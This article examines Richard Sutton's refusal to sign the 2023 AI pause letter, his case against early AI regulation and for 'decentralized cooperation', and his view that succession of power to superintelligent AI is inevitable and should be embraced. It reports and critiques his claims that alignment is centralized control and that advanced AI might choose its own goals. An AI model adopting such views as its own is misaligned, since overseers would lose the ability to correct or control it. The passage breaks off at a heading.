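# Richard Sutton's opposition to AI pauses and safety regulation

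## Sutton's refusal to sign the 2023 pause letter, and his position since

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Canada and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system, or agent, learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical signal called the reward. He began this work in the late 1970s as a doctoral student of Andrew Barto at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and the two later wrote the field's standard textbook. The Association for Computing Machinery gave them the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for laying the foundations of the method (ACM, 2025). Sutton is also chief scientific adviser of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, 2025). He led the Edmonton laboratory of Google's AI company, DeepMind, until Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed it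 in January 2023. That year he announced a non-profit, now called the Openmind Research Institute (Golob, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research*, 2023). He then worked for Keen Technologies, a start-up, which he left in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, a company, with his former student Khurram Javed (BetaKit, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, 2026).

In 2023 Sutton refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Since then he has argued that fears of human extinction are overblown, that early regulation of AI is a mistake, and that people should prepare for AI to take over the leading role in the world instead of resisting it. He disagrees on this with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Canadian journalists usually call the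 three men the country's "godfathers" of AI.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in March 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the heads of several other organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

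The signatories called on every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and most AI research could continue.

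The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. It also called on policymakers to work with developers on a lasting system of oversight, with new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. The letter was therefore a request for regulation as much as for a pause, and Sutton's later arguments are relevant to both.

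The signatories did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute later suggested that a pause could cover training runs above some computing threshold. Bengio did not expect six months to be enough. He wanted time for international talks and for better ways of auditing large models, and he told a press conference that "we have to start somewhere", according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded.

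The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* followed two months later. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they class that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention a pause, a law or a regulator, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Bengio and Hinton did, and so did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were building the most powerful systems. Two people close to Sutton also signed. One was his former student David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The other was Barto, who had also signed the pause letter.

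### Bengio's request and Sutton's answer

Sutton described his refusal in *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), a long article for the Canadian business news site The Logic. He told Brownell that Bengio had approached him about the pause letter, but "I wasn't interested at all." Nobody asked him about the extinction statement, and he guessed this was because his answer was by then obvious. He thought both texts belonged to one campaign, "a concerted effort in a very deliberate way" to shift the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public and politicians treat as respectable. He was very unhappy with the campaign.

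Sutton told Brownell that he had read books by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and by Max Tegmark, the physicist who is president of the Future of Life Institute. All three have written about the danger that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, would escape human control. Sutton found hypothetical scenarios in their books but did not think them plausible. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he said. He saw people "using all the levers to generate fear". He also criticized his fellow laureates, saying "Yoshua and Geoff have gone to the side of fear". He was extremely disappointed in both and thought they had no worthwhile arguments either.

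Taken literally, "no argument" is too strong. In an essay that Brownell describes, Yudkowsky argues that people who assume a superintelligence will be friendly are on an obvious path to catastrophe, and that researchers must therefore learn to align such a system with human values before anyone builds it. Sutton evidently rejects the premises, but this is still an argument. His remark about implausible scenarios is probably a better guide to what he meant. Brownell does not record which step of the argument Sutton thinks fails. Sutton explains that in his talks, chiefly one on succession in 2023 and one on the politics of AI at the Upper Bound conference in Edmonton in 2025.

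*Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (Snyder, 2023) reported that by June 2023 Meta's then chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, Google Brain founder Andrew Ng and the heads of several Canadian AI companies had, like Sutton, dismissed the extinction warnings. Their reasons differed from his. Nicole Janssen, co-head of the Edmonton company AltaML, wanted policymakers to do more about AI and worried that talk of extinction would get in the way. LeCun expected engineers to develop safeguards as the technology advanced. Both assumed that AI needed safety work, whereas Sutton came to object to the term "AI safety" itself.

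### The record from 2025 to 2026

On winning the Turing Award in March 2025, Sutton told BetaKit that "the doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown" (*New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*). His greatest fear was that AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems, and he was disappointed that fellow researchers were helping others to demonise their field. He did acknowledge some dangers. He said people should worry about believing what chatbots tell them, which he blamed on human gullibility rather than the technology. He would not work on military AI, and he thought nobody should be eager to build AI that projects force. He also thought governments could do a better job of retraining workers. The same week, he and his co-winner, Andrew Barto, acknowledged to Axios that highly intelligent systems could cause significant upheaval while society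 adjusts (*Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*, 2025).

Sutton told BetaKit that he saw a one-in-four chance of someone creating human-like intelligence by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, so he does not think AI is trivial or very far off.

In his opening keynote at the Inclusion Conference in Shanghai in September 2025, Sutton said that fear of AI is "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that ...", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). This time he also offered an alternative. Instead of trying to give everyone a common purpose, he recommended what he called decentralized cooperation, in which agents with different goals deal with one another to mutual benefit. He also predicted that the world will not reach a consensus on how to run itself, that people will eventually create true intelligence, that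 this intelligence will surpass today's humans, and that power will flow to the most intelligent agents. He advised embracing all this "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure".

By July 2026, when he spoke at the World AI Conference, also in Shanghai, his emphasis had moved to the technology. He said that some people fear AI and have reasons to exaggerate its importance and, above all, the speed of its progress. *图灵奖得主重磅发言* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports his complaint that the industry confuses computation with intelligence. In his view, today's systems pass human knowledge back to humans and cannot discover their own. He called current AI rather weak and unreliable, though very useful. Two days later he told reporters that the industry's median estimate for the arrival of general intelligence was 2040, possibly ten years sooner or twenty years later,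 according to *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He had himself given even odds to that year sixteen months earlier.

Sutton has held to his main claim since 2023. He thinks the fear of AI is unwarranted and that other people are deliberately spreading it. His supporting arguments have changed, however. In 2023 he complained of missing arguments and manipulation. By 2025 he had a political programme and was alleging that somebody profits from the fear. In 2026 he added that AI is weaker than frightened people suppose. This last point does little to answer the extinction warnings, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry mainly about systems much more capable than today's, and Sutton expects such systems too, quite possibly within his younger listeners' careers. If current AI is weak, there is reason to think we have more time, but that does not show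 that the later systems will be harmless.

### Words that belong to Barto

Some reports attribute the opposite position to Sutton. Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times interview with laureates Sutton and Barto, begins by stating that both had warned against the unsafe deployment of AI. But it was Barto who said, "Releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice", and who compared the practice to testing a bridge by having people use it. heise online's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*, based on the same interview, credits both men with a warning about the pace of development and the race between companies, but its quotations about safeguards and the profit motive are all Barto's.

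In that interview, Sutton instead dismissed the companies' talk of artificial general intelligence as hype and said that many things are going wrong in the world, but too much intelligence is not one of them. He may have agreed with some of what Barto said, but neither report quotes him saying so.

In a joint interview with the Associated Press, carried by the Daily Hampshire Gazette, Sutton called concerns about AI's threat to humanity overblown. Barto disagreed, saying, "You have to be cognizant of potential unexpected consequences." Axios reported that both men thought current fears overblown, but Barto's comments there were conditional on people taking sufficient caution. The Associated Press account of Barto is more believable, since he had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

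### Who gains from fear

The report of Sutton's 2025 Shanghai speech does not identify the people and organisations he believes benefit from fear of AI. The best evidence for his charge comes from Brownell, who had found two years earlier that the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety shared a significant donor, Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with people's careers and donations and had largely turned its attention to AI. Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate and government departments, and had made at least six grants to researchers in Canada for work on AI ethics and alignment. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell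 that such money was influencing what junior academics chose to study.

The two organisations also helped each other. Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, had signed the pause letter because of job losses and the misuse of personal data. Tegmark later tried to recruit him for the extinction statement in an email with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Brena declined, feeling that "something was off about this one".

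Amir Hajian of Arteria AI, a Toronto company, told Brownell he suspected that large firms welcomed strict safety rules because small competitors could not afford to follow them.

Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, told Brownell that the institute had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and had no affiliation with effective altruism. He said it had asked people in its network to sign the extinction statement because the statement reflected a shared goal. Bengio replied that he belonged to neither organisation, did not consider himself an effective altruist, and signed such letters to protect democracy and humanity's future. The Center for AI Safety did not reply on the record.

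The advocacy group AI Governance & Safety Canada published a fuller rebuttal, *AIGS's rebuttal to The Logic's article "Doom Inc"*. The group's founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, had received two grants, of US$87,000 and US$17,000, from a fund linked to effective altruism. The group objected that Brownell had attacked the funders without explaining the technical worries, about weapons and loss of control, that led them to give. It added that the concern would exist without effective altruism, and pointed to the hundreds of experts who had signed the extinction statement. It also argued that anyone following the money would find that spending on making AI more capable is 100 times greater than spending on making it safe. The group does not show how it reached that ratio, but the imbalance is certainly large.

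Sutton was right that there was a concerted effort, and Aguirre nearly concedes this in his reply. The claim that its leaders stir up fear for gain is much weaker. Donors who believe AI is dangerous will fund people who agree with them, so the pattern of grants would look the same if everyone involved were sincere. Hinton left his job at Google in 2023, by his own account to speak freely about the dangers, which makes a profit motive less likely in his case. Hajian's theory is somewhat plausible for the extinction statement, since the heads of leading AI companies signed it. It fits the pause letter badly, because the letter's main demand was that those companies stop training bigger models.

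Sutton has commercial interests in AI. In July 2026 he told 金 that Oak Lab is a for-profit company and that he was raising money for it, which was going well although nothing was final. On *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast that year from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he told his hosts, "I talked to you guys about investing today". Sequoia had earlier been one of several investors in a US$20 million round for Keen, as The Logic reported when Sutton joined that company. In his World AI Conference speech, Sutton said that training on human data had reached its limit and that machines must learn from experience. He gave the speech within days of the launch of a company built on that idea.

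None of this shows that he is insincere. He turned Bengio down three years before Oak Lab existed, and he has pursued learning from experience since the 1970s, including long periods when it was unpopular. But if a financial stake were enough to discredit people who warn about AI, it would discredit him too.

Motives matter when someone asks to be believed on authority. The extinction statement contains no reasoning, and the Center for AI Safety says one of its purposes is to show how many experts take the risk seriously. The statement relies on its signatories' authority, so it is fair to ask what they stand to gain. It is also fair to ask this of a Turing Award winner who tells an interviewer that the concerns are overblown. But Yudkowsky's reasoning about unfriendly superintelligence is sound or unsound regardless of who paid for his research, so Sutton cannot answer it by pointing to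 the donors.

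## His case for decentralized cooperation and against early regulation

Sutton also has a political argument against regulating AI, which could be right even if everyone who warns about AI were sincere. He made it in 2025 in talks in Edmonton in May, Singapore and Beijing in June, and Shanghai and Heidelberg in September. The Edmonton talk, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), was his first large public lecture after the Turing Award, and he gave it at Upper Bound, the annual conference of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. In February 2026 he gave a talk called *The future of AI* (2026) at a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles. In its abstract, Sutton wrote that "the politics of AI parallels the politics of people", and that in both we should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and look for decentralized cooperation.

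### The argument in four steps

Put together, the talks give this argument:

1. Agents, whether people or machines, have different goals.
2. Societies flourish when agents with different goals cooperate.
3. Centralized control, which people demand out of fear, damages cooperation.
4. The same holds for a society that includes AI.

Sutton concludes that people should resist calls for central control of AI.

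Sutton does not think differing goals are a problem that needs solving. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that at a Toronto conference in 2023 he argued that people find common ground despite their different aims and that AI agents could do the same. He thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and he asked who would have the authority to define them. Differences can even help, as when a baker and a shoemaker trade because each wants what the other has. In Beijing, Sutton used economies and markets as his examples, according to a summary of the talk by the blogger yfgit2012. In Edmonton, he explicitly included machines among the agents that can pursue different goals to mutual benefit, according to Ground News' *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* (2025).

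In Shanghai, Sutton called cooperation humanity's greatest superpower and said people use language and money to cooperate better than any other animal (李, 2025, *外滩大会:图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿提出AI正进入“经验时代”*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu).

Sutton gave his fullest account of the damage from central control in a lecture at the National University of Singapore, which NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes. "So many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", he said there, and such control would hold back cooperation, "the source of all that is good in the world". He expected central authorities to take too much power and become authoritarian, or to burden everyone's life with "a sort of sclerotic friction". He also thought fearful demands for control could turn groups that are well able to live in peace against each other.

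Sutton's claim about trade and cooperation among people is standard economics, and few of his critics would dispute it. His claim about fear is weaker. He treats fear as a sign that a demand is unreasonable, but fear can also lead to sensible precautions, as when people build sea walls because they are afraid of floods. To show that a rule is a mistake, he has to show that the danger is small, or that the rule would do little about it or do too much harm. So his political argument relies on his separate view that the dangers of AI are exaggerated.

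He also counts alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, as centralized control. According to 李, he said in Shanghai that pushing for aligned goals comes from the distrust of "us versus them" thinking and may hold back innovation and social progress. It is odd to call alignment centralized, because many companies build AI systems and each decides how its own should behave. If a company trains a model to follow its customers' instructions, no central authority is involved, and the customers still have different goals. Alignment would be centralized in Sutton's sense if one body chose the goals of every AI system. His objection to ordinary alignment seems to be that some advanced AI systems should be free to choose their own goals, more like citizens than tools. In Toronto he made an exception for systems such as self-driving vehicles.

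### Why he compares safety rules to tariffs

At Upper Bound, Sutton cited calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power as examples of centralized control over AI. He likened these to speech restrictions and tariffs, which he regards as ways to control populations, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'*.

These measures are presumably alike in that an authority forbids or taxes something that willing people would otherwise do together. Speech restrictions come between a speaker and an audience that wants to listen. A tariff makes foreign goods more expensive, although buyer and seller would both gain from the sale. An AI pause stops researchers from training models that they want to build and others want to use, and a cap on computing power limits what they can attempt. Governments also tend to justify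 these measures by pointing to a threatening outsider, such as a foreign competitor or a machine.

But a tariff mostly hurts the people who wanted to trade, whereas safety advocates worry about harm to people who never agreed to the deal. If a company releases a model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital had no part in the deal between the company and its customer. Governments limit pollution and inspect aircraft for similar reasons. Whether AI rules are more like tariffs or pollution limits depends on how much harm AI does to bystanders, a factual question that the comparison can't settle.

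A pause also doesn't have to be imposed by a central authority. The pause letter first asked laboratories to agree to stop, with a government moratorium as the fallback. If rivals with different goals agree to stop because each expects to be safer, they are cooperating in a decentralized way by Sutton's own definition. An arms treaty between two hostile states is another example. His objection applies much better to the government moratorium than to a voluntary agreement.

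### The Heidelberg remarks

Sutton spoke most extensively about regulation on September 15, 2025, at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a meeting in Germany where prizewinning mathematicians and computer scientists talk with young researchers. A reporter from BTA, the Bulgarian news agency, asked him about an expert group that had advised the United Nations to create a framework for artificial general intelligence. According to BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025), Sutton firmly rejected the idea and said it was "far too early" to regulate AI. He wanted "permissionless innovation", which lets people build and release new technology without prior approval, because he thought AI was still at the stage of innovation.

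Sutton argued that regulation was premature because the field is too new and most of what companies now offer is computation, not intelligence. He also did not know how anyone could regulate something genuinely intelligent.

These reasons don't fit together very well. If the field is too new to regulate, regulation should wait until it matures. But if nobody can regulate a genuinely intelligent system, waiting for one means waiting until regulation is impossible. And if today's systems are mere computation, they are products, which governments have long experience of regulating. Sutton's exception for self-driving vehicles suggests that he might accept product regulation for some of them.

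He then asked who would be in control. He told the journalists that neither he nor they were. If people want someone to be in control, he said, they will end up with a government, perhaps the American one, and perhaps with Donald Trump. He thought it reasonable for people to control their own lives but not the lives of others. In his view, people fear that others will control them, so "we try to grasp a control that we have never really had".

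The alternative, he said, is a world with "no dominant forces". He thought nations already live this way, since none dominates all the others. He compared his ideal society to coral reefs and jungles, where many forces compete and none completely dominates, and he would be happy to live in such a world. He argued that dystopia follows whenever one entity gains dominant control. He told the journalists that he holds libertarian views and accepted that not everyone would agree with him.

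Sutton is right to ask who would be in control. A body that could stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world would need great powers of inspection and force, and anyone who proposes one has to explain what would stop it from abusing them. But most regulation doesn't need such powers. Aviation authorities, for example, ground aircraft without dominating the countries they work in. Sutton moves quickly from discussing a regulator to discussing a dominant power, and he would need to show why a regulator tends to become one.

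The coral reef is a strange model for somebody who values cooperation. Some reef species cooperate, such as corals and the algae that live inside them and feed them, but many of the animals live by eating other animals. A reef without a dominant species may keep its variety for a very long time without protecting any particular fish. Nations are a closer match, but when they have kept the peace, they have done so partly with armies and alliances, and strong states have often taken land from weak ones. Sutton also remarked that the modern world has no slavery. Legal slavery has ended, but largely because governments banned it and enforced the ban.

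### When is it better to trade than to take?

Decentralized cooperation depends on each party gaining from it, as a simple example (not Sutton's own) shows. Suppose A owns a tool worth 3 to A and 8 to B. If B buys it for 5, A gains 5 − 3 = 2 and B gains 8 − 5 = 3. They share no goal, and nobody had to order them to trade.

Now suppose that B can also seize the tool, at a cost c that includes the effort, any damage and any punishment. B gains 8 − c by seizing it. Trade is at least as good for B only if 3 ≥ 8 − c, so c must be at least 5, which is also the price of the tool. B will therefore buy the tool as long as seizing it would cost at least as much.

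If c is only 1, B gains 7 by seizing the tool and A loses 3. Their combined gain is 4, compared with 5 from trade, but B still prefers seizure. A can sometimes prevent this by lowering the price. If c is 4, a price just below 4 makes buying better for B than seizing, and A still gains almost 1. If c is below 3, A can prevent seizure only by selling the tool for less than it is worth to A. A may agree to that rather than lose the tool for nothing, but this is closer to paying protection money than to cooperation.

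B stands to lose a lot by taking the tool if A is strong enough to defend it, or if someone else will punish B for taking it. Cooperation without a common authority therefore depends on the parties having comparable power, and where their power is unequal it depends on enforcement. Repeated dealings help somewhat, since A and A's friends can refuse to deal with B after a theft. But that threat works only while B needs something from them, so it is also a form of power over B.

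Greater skill at pursuing one's own goals does not solve this problem. *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a game with an outcome that is very good for both players, where moving away from it makes things worse for both. But the game's only equilibrium, an outcome where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, is "as bad as it can possibly be". If both players use a typical learning algorithm that maximizes its own payoff, they eventually end up there. This is awkward for Sutton, who has spent his career working on agents that learn to maximize their own reward.

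The same talk also contains some support for his case. AI agents could let each other read their source code, which can produce cooperation even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player normally does better by betraying the other. Agents that can check one another's intentions might need less policing than people do.

In Singapore, Sutton gave his own answer to the general problem. He said that people are to blame for the dangers of AI and should change the world that AI systems live in instead of changing the systems. He reasoned that agents that grow up where cooperation is not rational will not cooperate, so he wants a world in which AI sees "that cooperation is the natural thing to do". In the example, this means keeping c high. An introduction to cooperative AI from the University of Waterloo (2025) describes a similar "planner perspective", in which researchers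 improve policy and social infrastructure so that a whole population cooperates better.

He has also suggested who would keep c high. According to 李, he told his Shanghai audience that institutions such as markets and governments both promote cooperation and punish those who damage it, and he called for supporting such institutions. This answer is sensible, but it concedes a good deal, because a government that punishes AI developers or AI systems for damaging cooperation is regulating them. His disagreement with safety advocates must then be about which rules to have, how soon to have them, and how much power to give whoever enforces them.

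Sutton also expects power to flow to AI systems more intelligent than today's humans, which makes his answer harder to rely on. For those systems c would fall, because they would be better at taking things and the governments that are supposed to punish them would be weaker than the systems themselves. Sutton might reply that many powerful AI systems would keep one another in check, like the creatures on his reef, but they could do that without protecting anything that belongs to humans. This problem is less troubling to someone who, like Sutton, already thinks people should welcome AI as their successor.

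### Open research and military work

Sutton mostly conducts his research in line with his political views. His non-profit, the Openmind Research Institute, makes all its research freely available, and he told his Singapore audience that "no country can dominate and control this research output". NUS reports that he planned to put the institute's headquarters in Singapore, where researchers do not have to sign agreements that keep their work from certain other countries. He pointed out that other fields routinely share knowledge freely, whereas in AI people often cite national security as a reason to withhold it.

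In July 2026 he told 金, the Yicai interviewer, that the more widely knowledge spreads, the more widely people share in the benefits of technology. He added that greater transparency about frontier knowledge lowers the risk of misuse. He made an exception for some core technology, which he said needs short-term patent protection because frontier research is expensive and companies must earn the money to pay for it. But he said nobody can keep a technical secret forever.

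Sharing knowledge does tend to even out power, at least among those who can afford the computers to use it, and decentralized cooperation needs comparable power. Outsiders can also find faults in work that they can inspect. But published research reaches attackers too, and where it helps them more than it helps defenders, it makes seizure easier. Sutton's claim that openness reduces misuse therefore holds only for some knowledge. He also makes an exception for patents, which are valuable because courts stop other people from using an invention without permission. In doing so, he accepts a state limit on permissionless innovation for the sake of innovation.

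His refusal to work on military AI fits the trade example, because weapons make it easier to take what belongs to others. But one scientist's refusal does little to stop anyone else from building them, and a state that gives them up alone may only make itself easier to rob. Changing that would require an agreement between rival states, with some way to check that each complies.

### State laws and a forced withdrawal

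By late 2026, American states had adopted AI rules that can be used to test Sutton's claim that regulation means central control. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the trade publication The Paypers reported in November. It will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

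Sutton's warning does not fit these laws well. Having to publish a framework, report an incident or submit to a yearly audit is different from needing the state's permission to train or release a model, so the laws still allow permissionless innovation. No single authority is in charge, since three legislatures passed separate laws with different deadlines. The duty to disclose is close to something Sutton recommends, because it lets outsiders learn what the most powerful developers are doing.

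Sutton would have a stronger case if he objected to the burden of compliance. Companies must follow several sets of rules at once, and audits cost money. New York's revenue threshold exempts start-ups, which partly answers the worry that safety rules protect large firms from small competitors. Legislators could also extend these laws later, for instance by requiring a good audit before release. Sutton's objection would then apply, because that requirement would be a licence. This possibility is a reason to watch how the laws develop, but the current reporting duty doesn't amount to central control.

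The federal government has come much closer to what he fears. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

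Here one national government decided whether the public could use particular models, and the public could not see the terms of the framework that government was setting up. In Heidelberg, Sutton had asked who would be in control and suggested it might be Donald Trump. Nine months later, Trump's Commerce Department exercised that control. The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks and fell far short of a dystopia, but it showed how quickly a government can take this kind of control.

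It gives less support to his advice to put off regulation. The Commerce Department already had export controls, so it did not need a new AI safety law to act against Anthropic, and it could have done the same if the states had passed no AI laws. Sutton would no doubt object to export controls on AI as well, given his dislike of national-security limits on research. But people who share his fear of arbitrary power have a reason to want some legislation soon, with published criteria, time limits and a right of appeal to the courts, so that officials cannot make up the rules as they go.

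## Why he thinks succession to AI should not be feared

Sutton's political argument would apply even if AI never became much smarter than it is today. He also opposes a pause because he expects AI or augmented humans to take over the leading role in the world. If this succession is inevitable, stopping AI is futile, and it is also wrong if the succession can be good.

### The Shanghai talk of 2023

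Sutton made this case in *AI Succession*, his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 7, 2023, less than four months after the pause letter. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2023) in his newsletter, *Import AI 340*, Sutton thought that people would create machines that surpass them, and that these machines would then replace humanity as the main force behind progress. He thought our species could arrange a "comfortable retirement" if it managed the transition carefully, and he did not predict that the machines would kill anyone. Turing Post's newsletter *FOD#20* reports that he expected enhanced humans to come first and AIs after them, and that this succession "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

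Sutton held this view before the pause letter. Amii's *Richard Sutton keynote AI Week 2022* describes a talk from the year before the letter, in which he urged Alberta to try to understand intelligence well enough to create, or become, beings of greater intelligence. He compared the importance of doing so to "the rise of human life on Earth".

At the Upper Bound conference in May 2023, Sutton also explained why he thinks people fear AI. According to fishpoint's summary in the Korean blog post *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, he said that strong tribes have often enslaved or massacred weak ones, so people expect a more intelligent machine to do the same to them and conclude that they must control AI so that it serves only humans. Sutton rejects that conclusion, but his explanation doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. If strong groups really have treated weak ones this way, that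 history is some evidence of what very unequal power leads to.

The "comfortable retirement" also depends on careful management, and the people who signed the pause letter wanted time for that. Sutton would need to say what careful management involves if it excludes slowing down.

### Is succession inevitable?

Sutton gave a more exact version of the argument in September 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. Its premises are the four predictions that he also made in Shanghai that month:

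1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. Patel accepted all four premises and the conclusion, so they disagreed about what kind of succession to aim for.

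The premise that humanity has no unified authority is true today, but policy could change that, for example through a treaty to pause AI. States would have to agree only on that one limit, not on how to run the world. In 1987, during the Cold War, rival states agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. An AI treaty would be much harder to keep. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals, whereas a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain an enormous advantage over countries that complied. Sutton is probably right that states could not hold to a ban forever.

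Sutton predicts that researchers will come to understand intelligence. Governments can speed this up by funding research or slow it down by limiting computing power, but it is hard to see how they could prevent it permanently.

The claim that AI will become superintelligent is also a prediction, and many of Sutton's opponents share it. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, Stuart Russell argues that people must plan for AI that exceeds human capabilities, and that almost nobody considers it impossible. He concludes that human control is essential. Governments could in principle forbid systems above some level of ability, but nearly all of them would have to enforce the rule, so the prediction depends heavily on the lack of a common authority.

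Sutton predicts that power will go to the most intelligent, but whether it does depends partly on policy. Among humans his claim is only loosely true, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries, and elections, inheritance and armies have more to do with who does. It looks stronger when we compare humans with other animals. But legislators can decide whether an AI system may own property, sign contracts or command weapons. A government that treated some AI systems as citizens, as Sutton suggests, would speed up the transfer of power that he calls inevitable.

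He told Patel that the four premises "seem clear and sure to happen". If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The premises are probably not independent, so the true figure could be higher, but it would still fall short of certainty. Sutton may have accepted a similar point on a panel in Toronto in June 2023. According to Rifat, the panel agreed that technological progress often looks inevitable, but that history contains unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can make a difference.

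A bigger problem with using the argument against the pause letter is that none of Sutton's premises includes a date. Succession could be certain in the long run and still happen in 2040 or 2140, depending on what people do. A six-month pause, or even a twenty-year one, is consistent with everything he told Patel. At most, his argument shows that a permanent ban would fail. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people would do with the time and what they would lose by waiting, such as earlier medical advances.

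### Why he thinks it can be good

Sutton recognizes that something can be both inevitable and terrible, and he told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes. But he doesn't always separate the question of whether succession is inevitable from whether it is good. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk in Los Angeles, he wrote that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". That conclusion doesn't follow unless the step is also good. In a 2025 talk on his plans for building superintelligence, summarized in a blog post by galtay, he made the two claims separately, saying that superintelligent agents are coming and that they will be good for the world.

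In his conversation with Patel, Sutton began his case for optimism by saying that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and think better. He argued that finding out what intelligence is would therefore be a great success for science and the humanities.

He then asked Patel to take "the point of view of the universe". On this view there have been four great stages: dust, stars, life on planets, and now designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers who understand intelligence could change it deliberately and much faster, and the AIs they build could design other AIs. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this transition.

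It would certainly be a momentous change, but that does not make it good. Life did not replace the stars, so a new stage doesn't have to push the previous one aside. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick also wrote of the point of view of the universe, meaning an impartial standpoint from which one individual's good matters no more than another's. From that standpoint, harm to billions of people would count heavily against succession, and it would matter a great deal whether the new entities could enjoy anything. Sutton's account of the four stages does not cover either point.

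His contrast between replication and design also fits today's AI badly. He told Patel that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are "so uncontrolled, so unknown" that they are a poor way to do science. If companies reach superintelligence by developing these models further, they will have produced a mind without understanding it, much as parents do. Sutton expects a different method to succeed, so he can reply that humanity's actual successors will be better understood, but then his optimism depends on that technical forecast.

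His other main comparison is with children. Sutton thinks people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to see them as "not us" and be horrified. He finds it strange that people could have a choice about something they feel so strongly about. He is right that biology doesn't settle the matter, since adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. But parents also worry about how their children will turn out, and Patel pressed him on this.

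### Patel's objections

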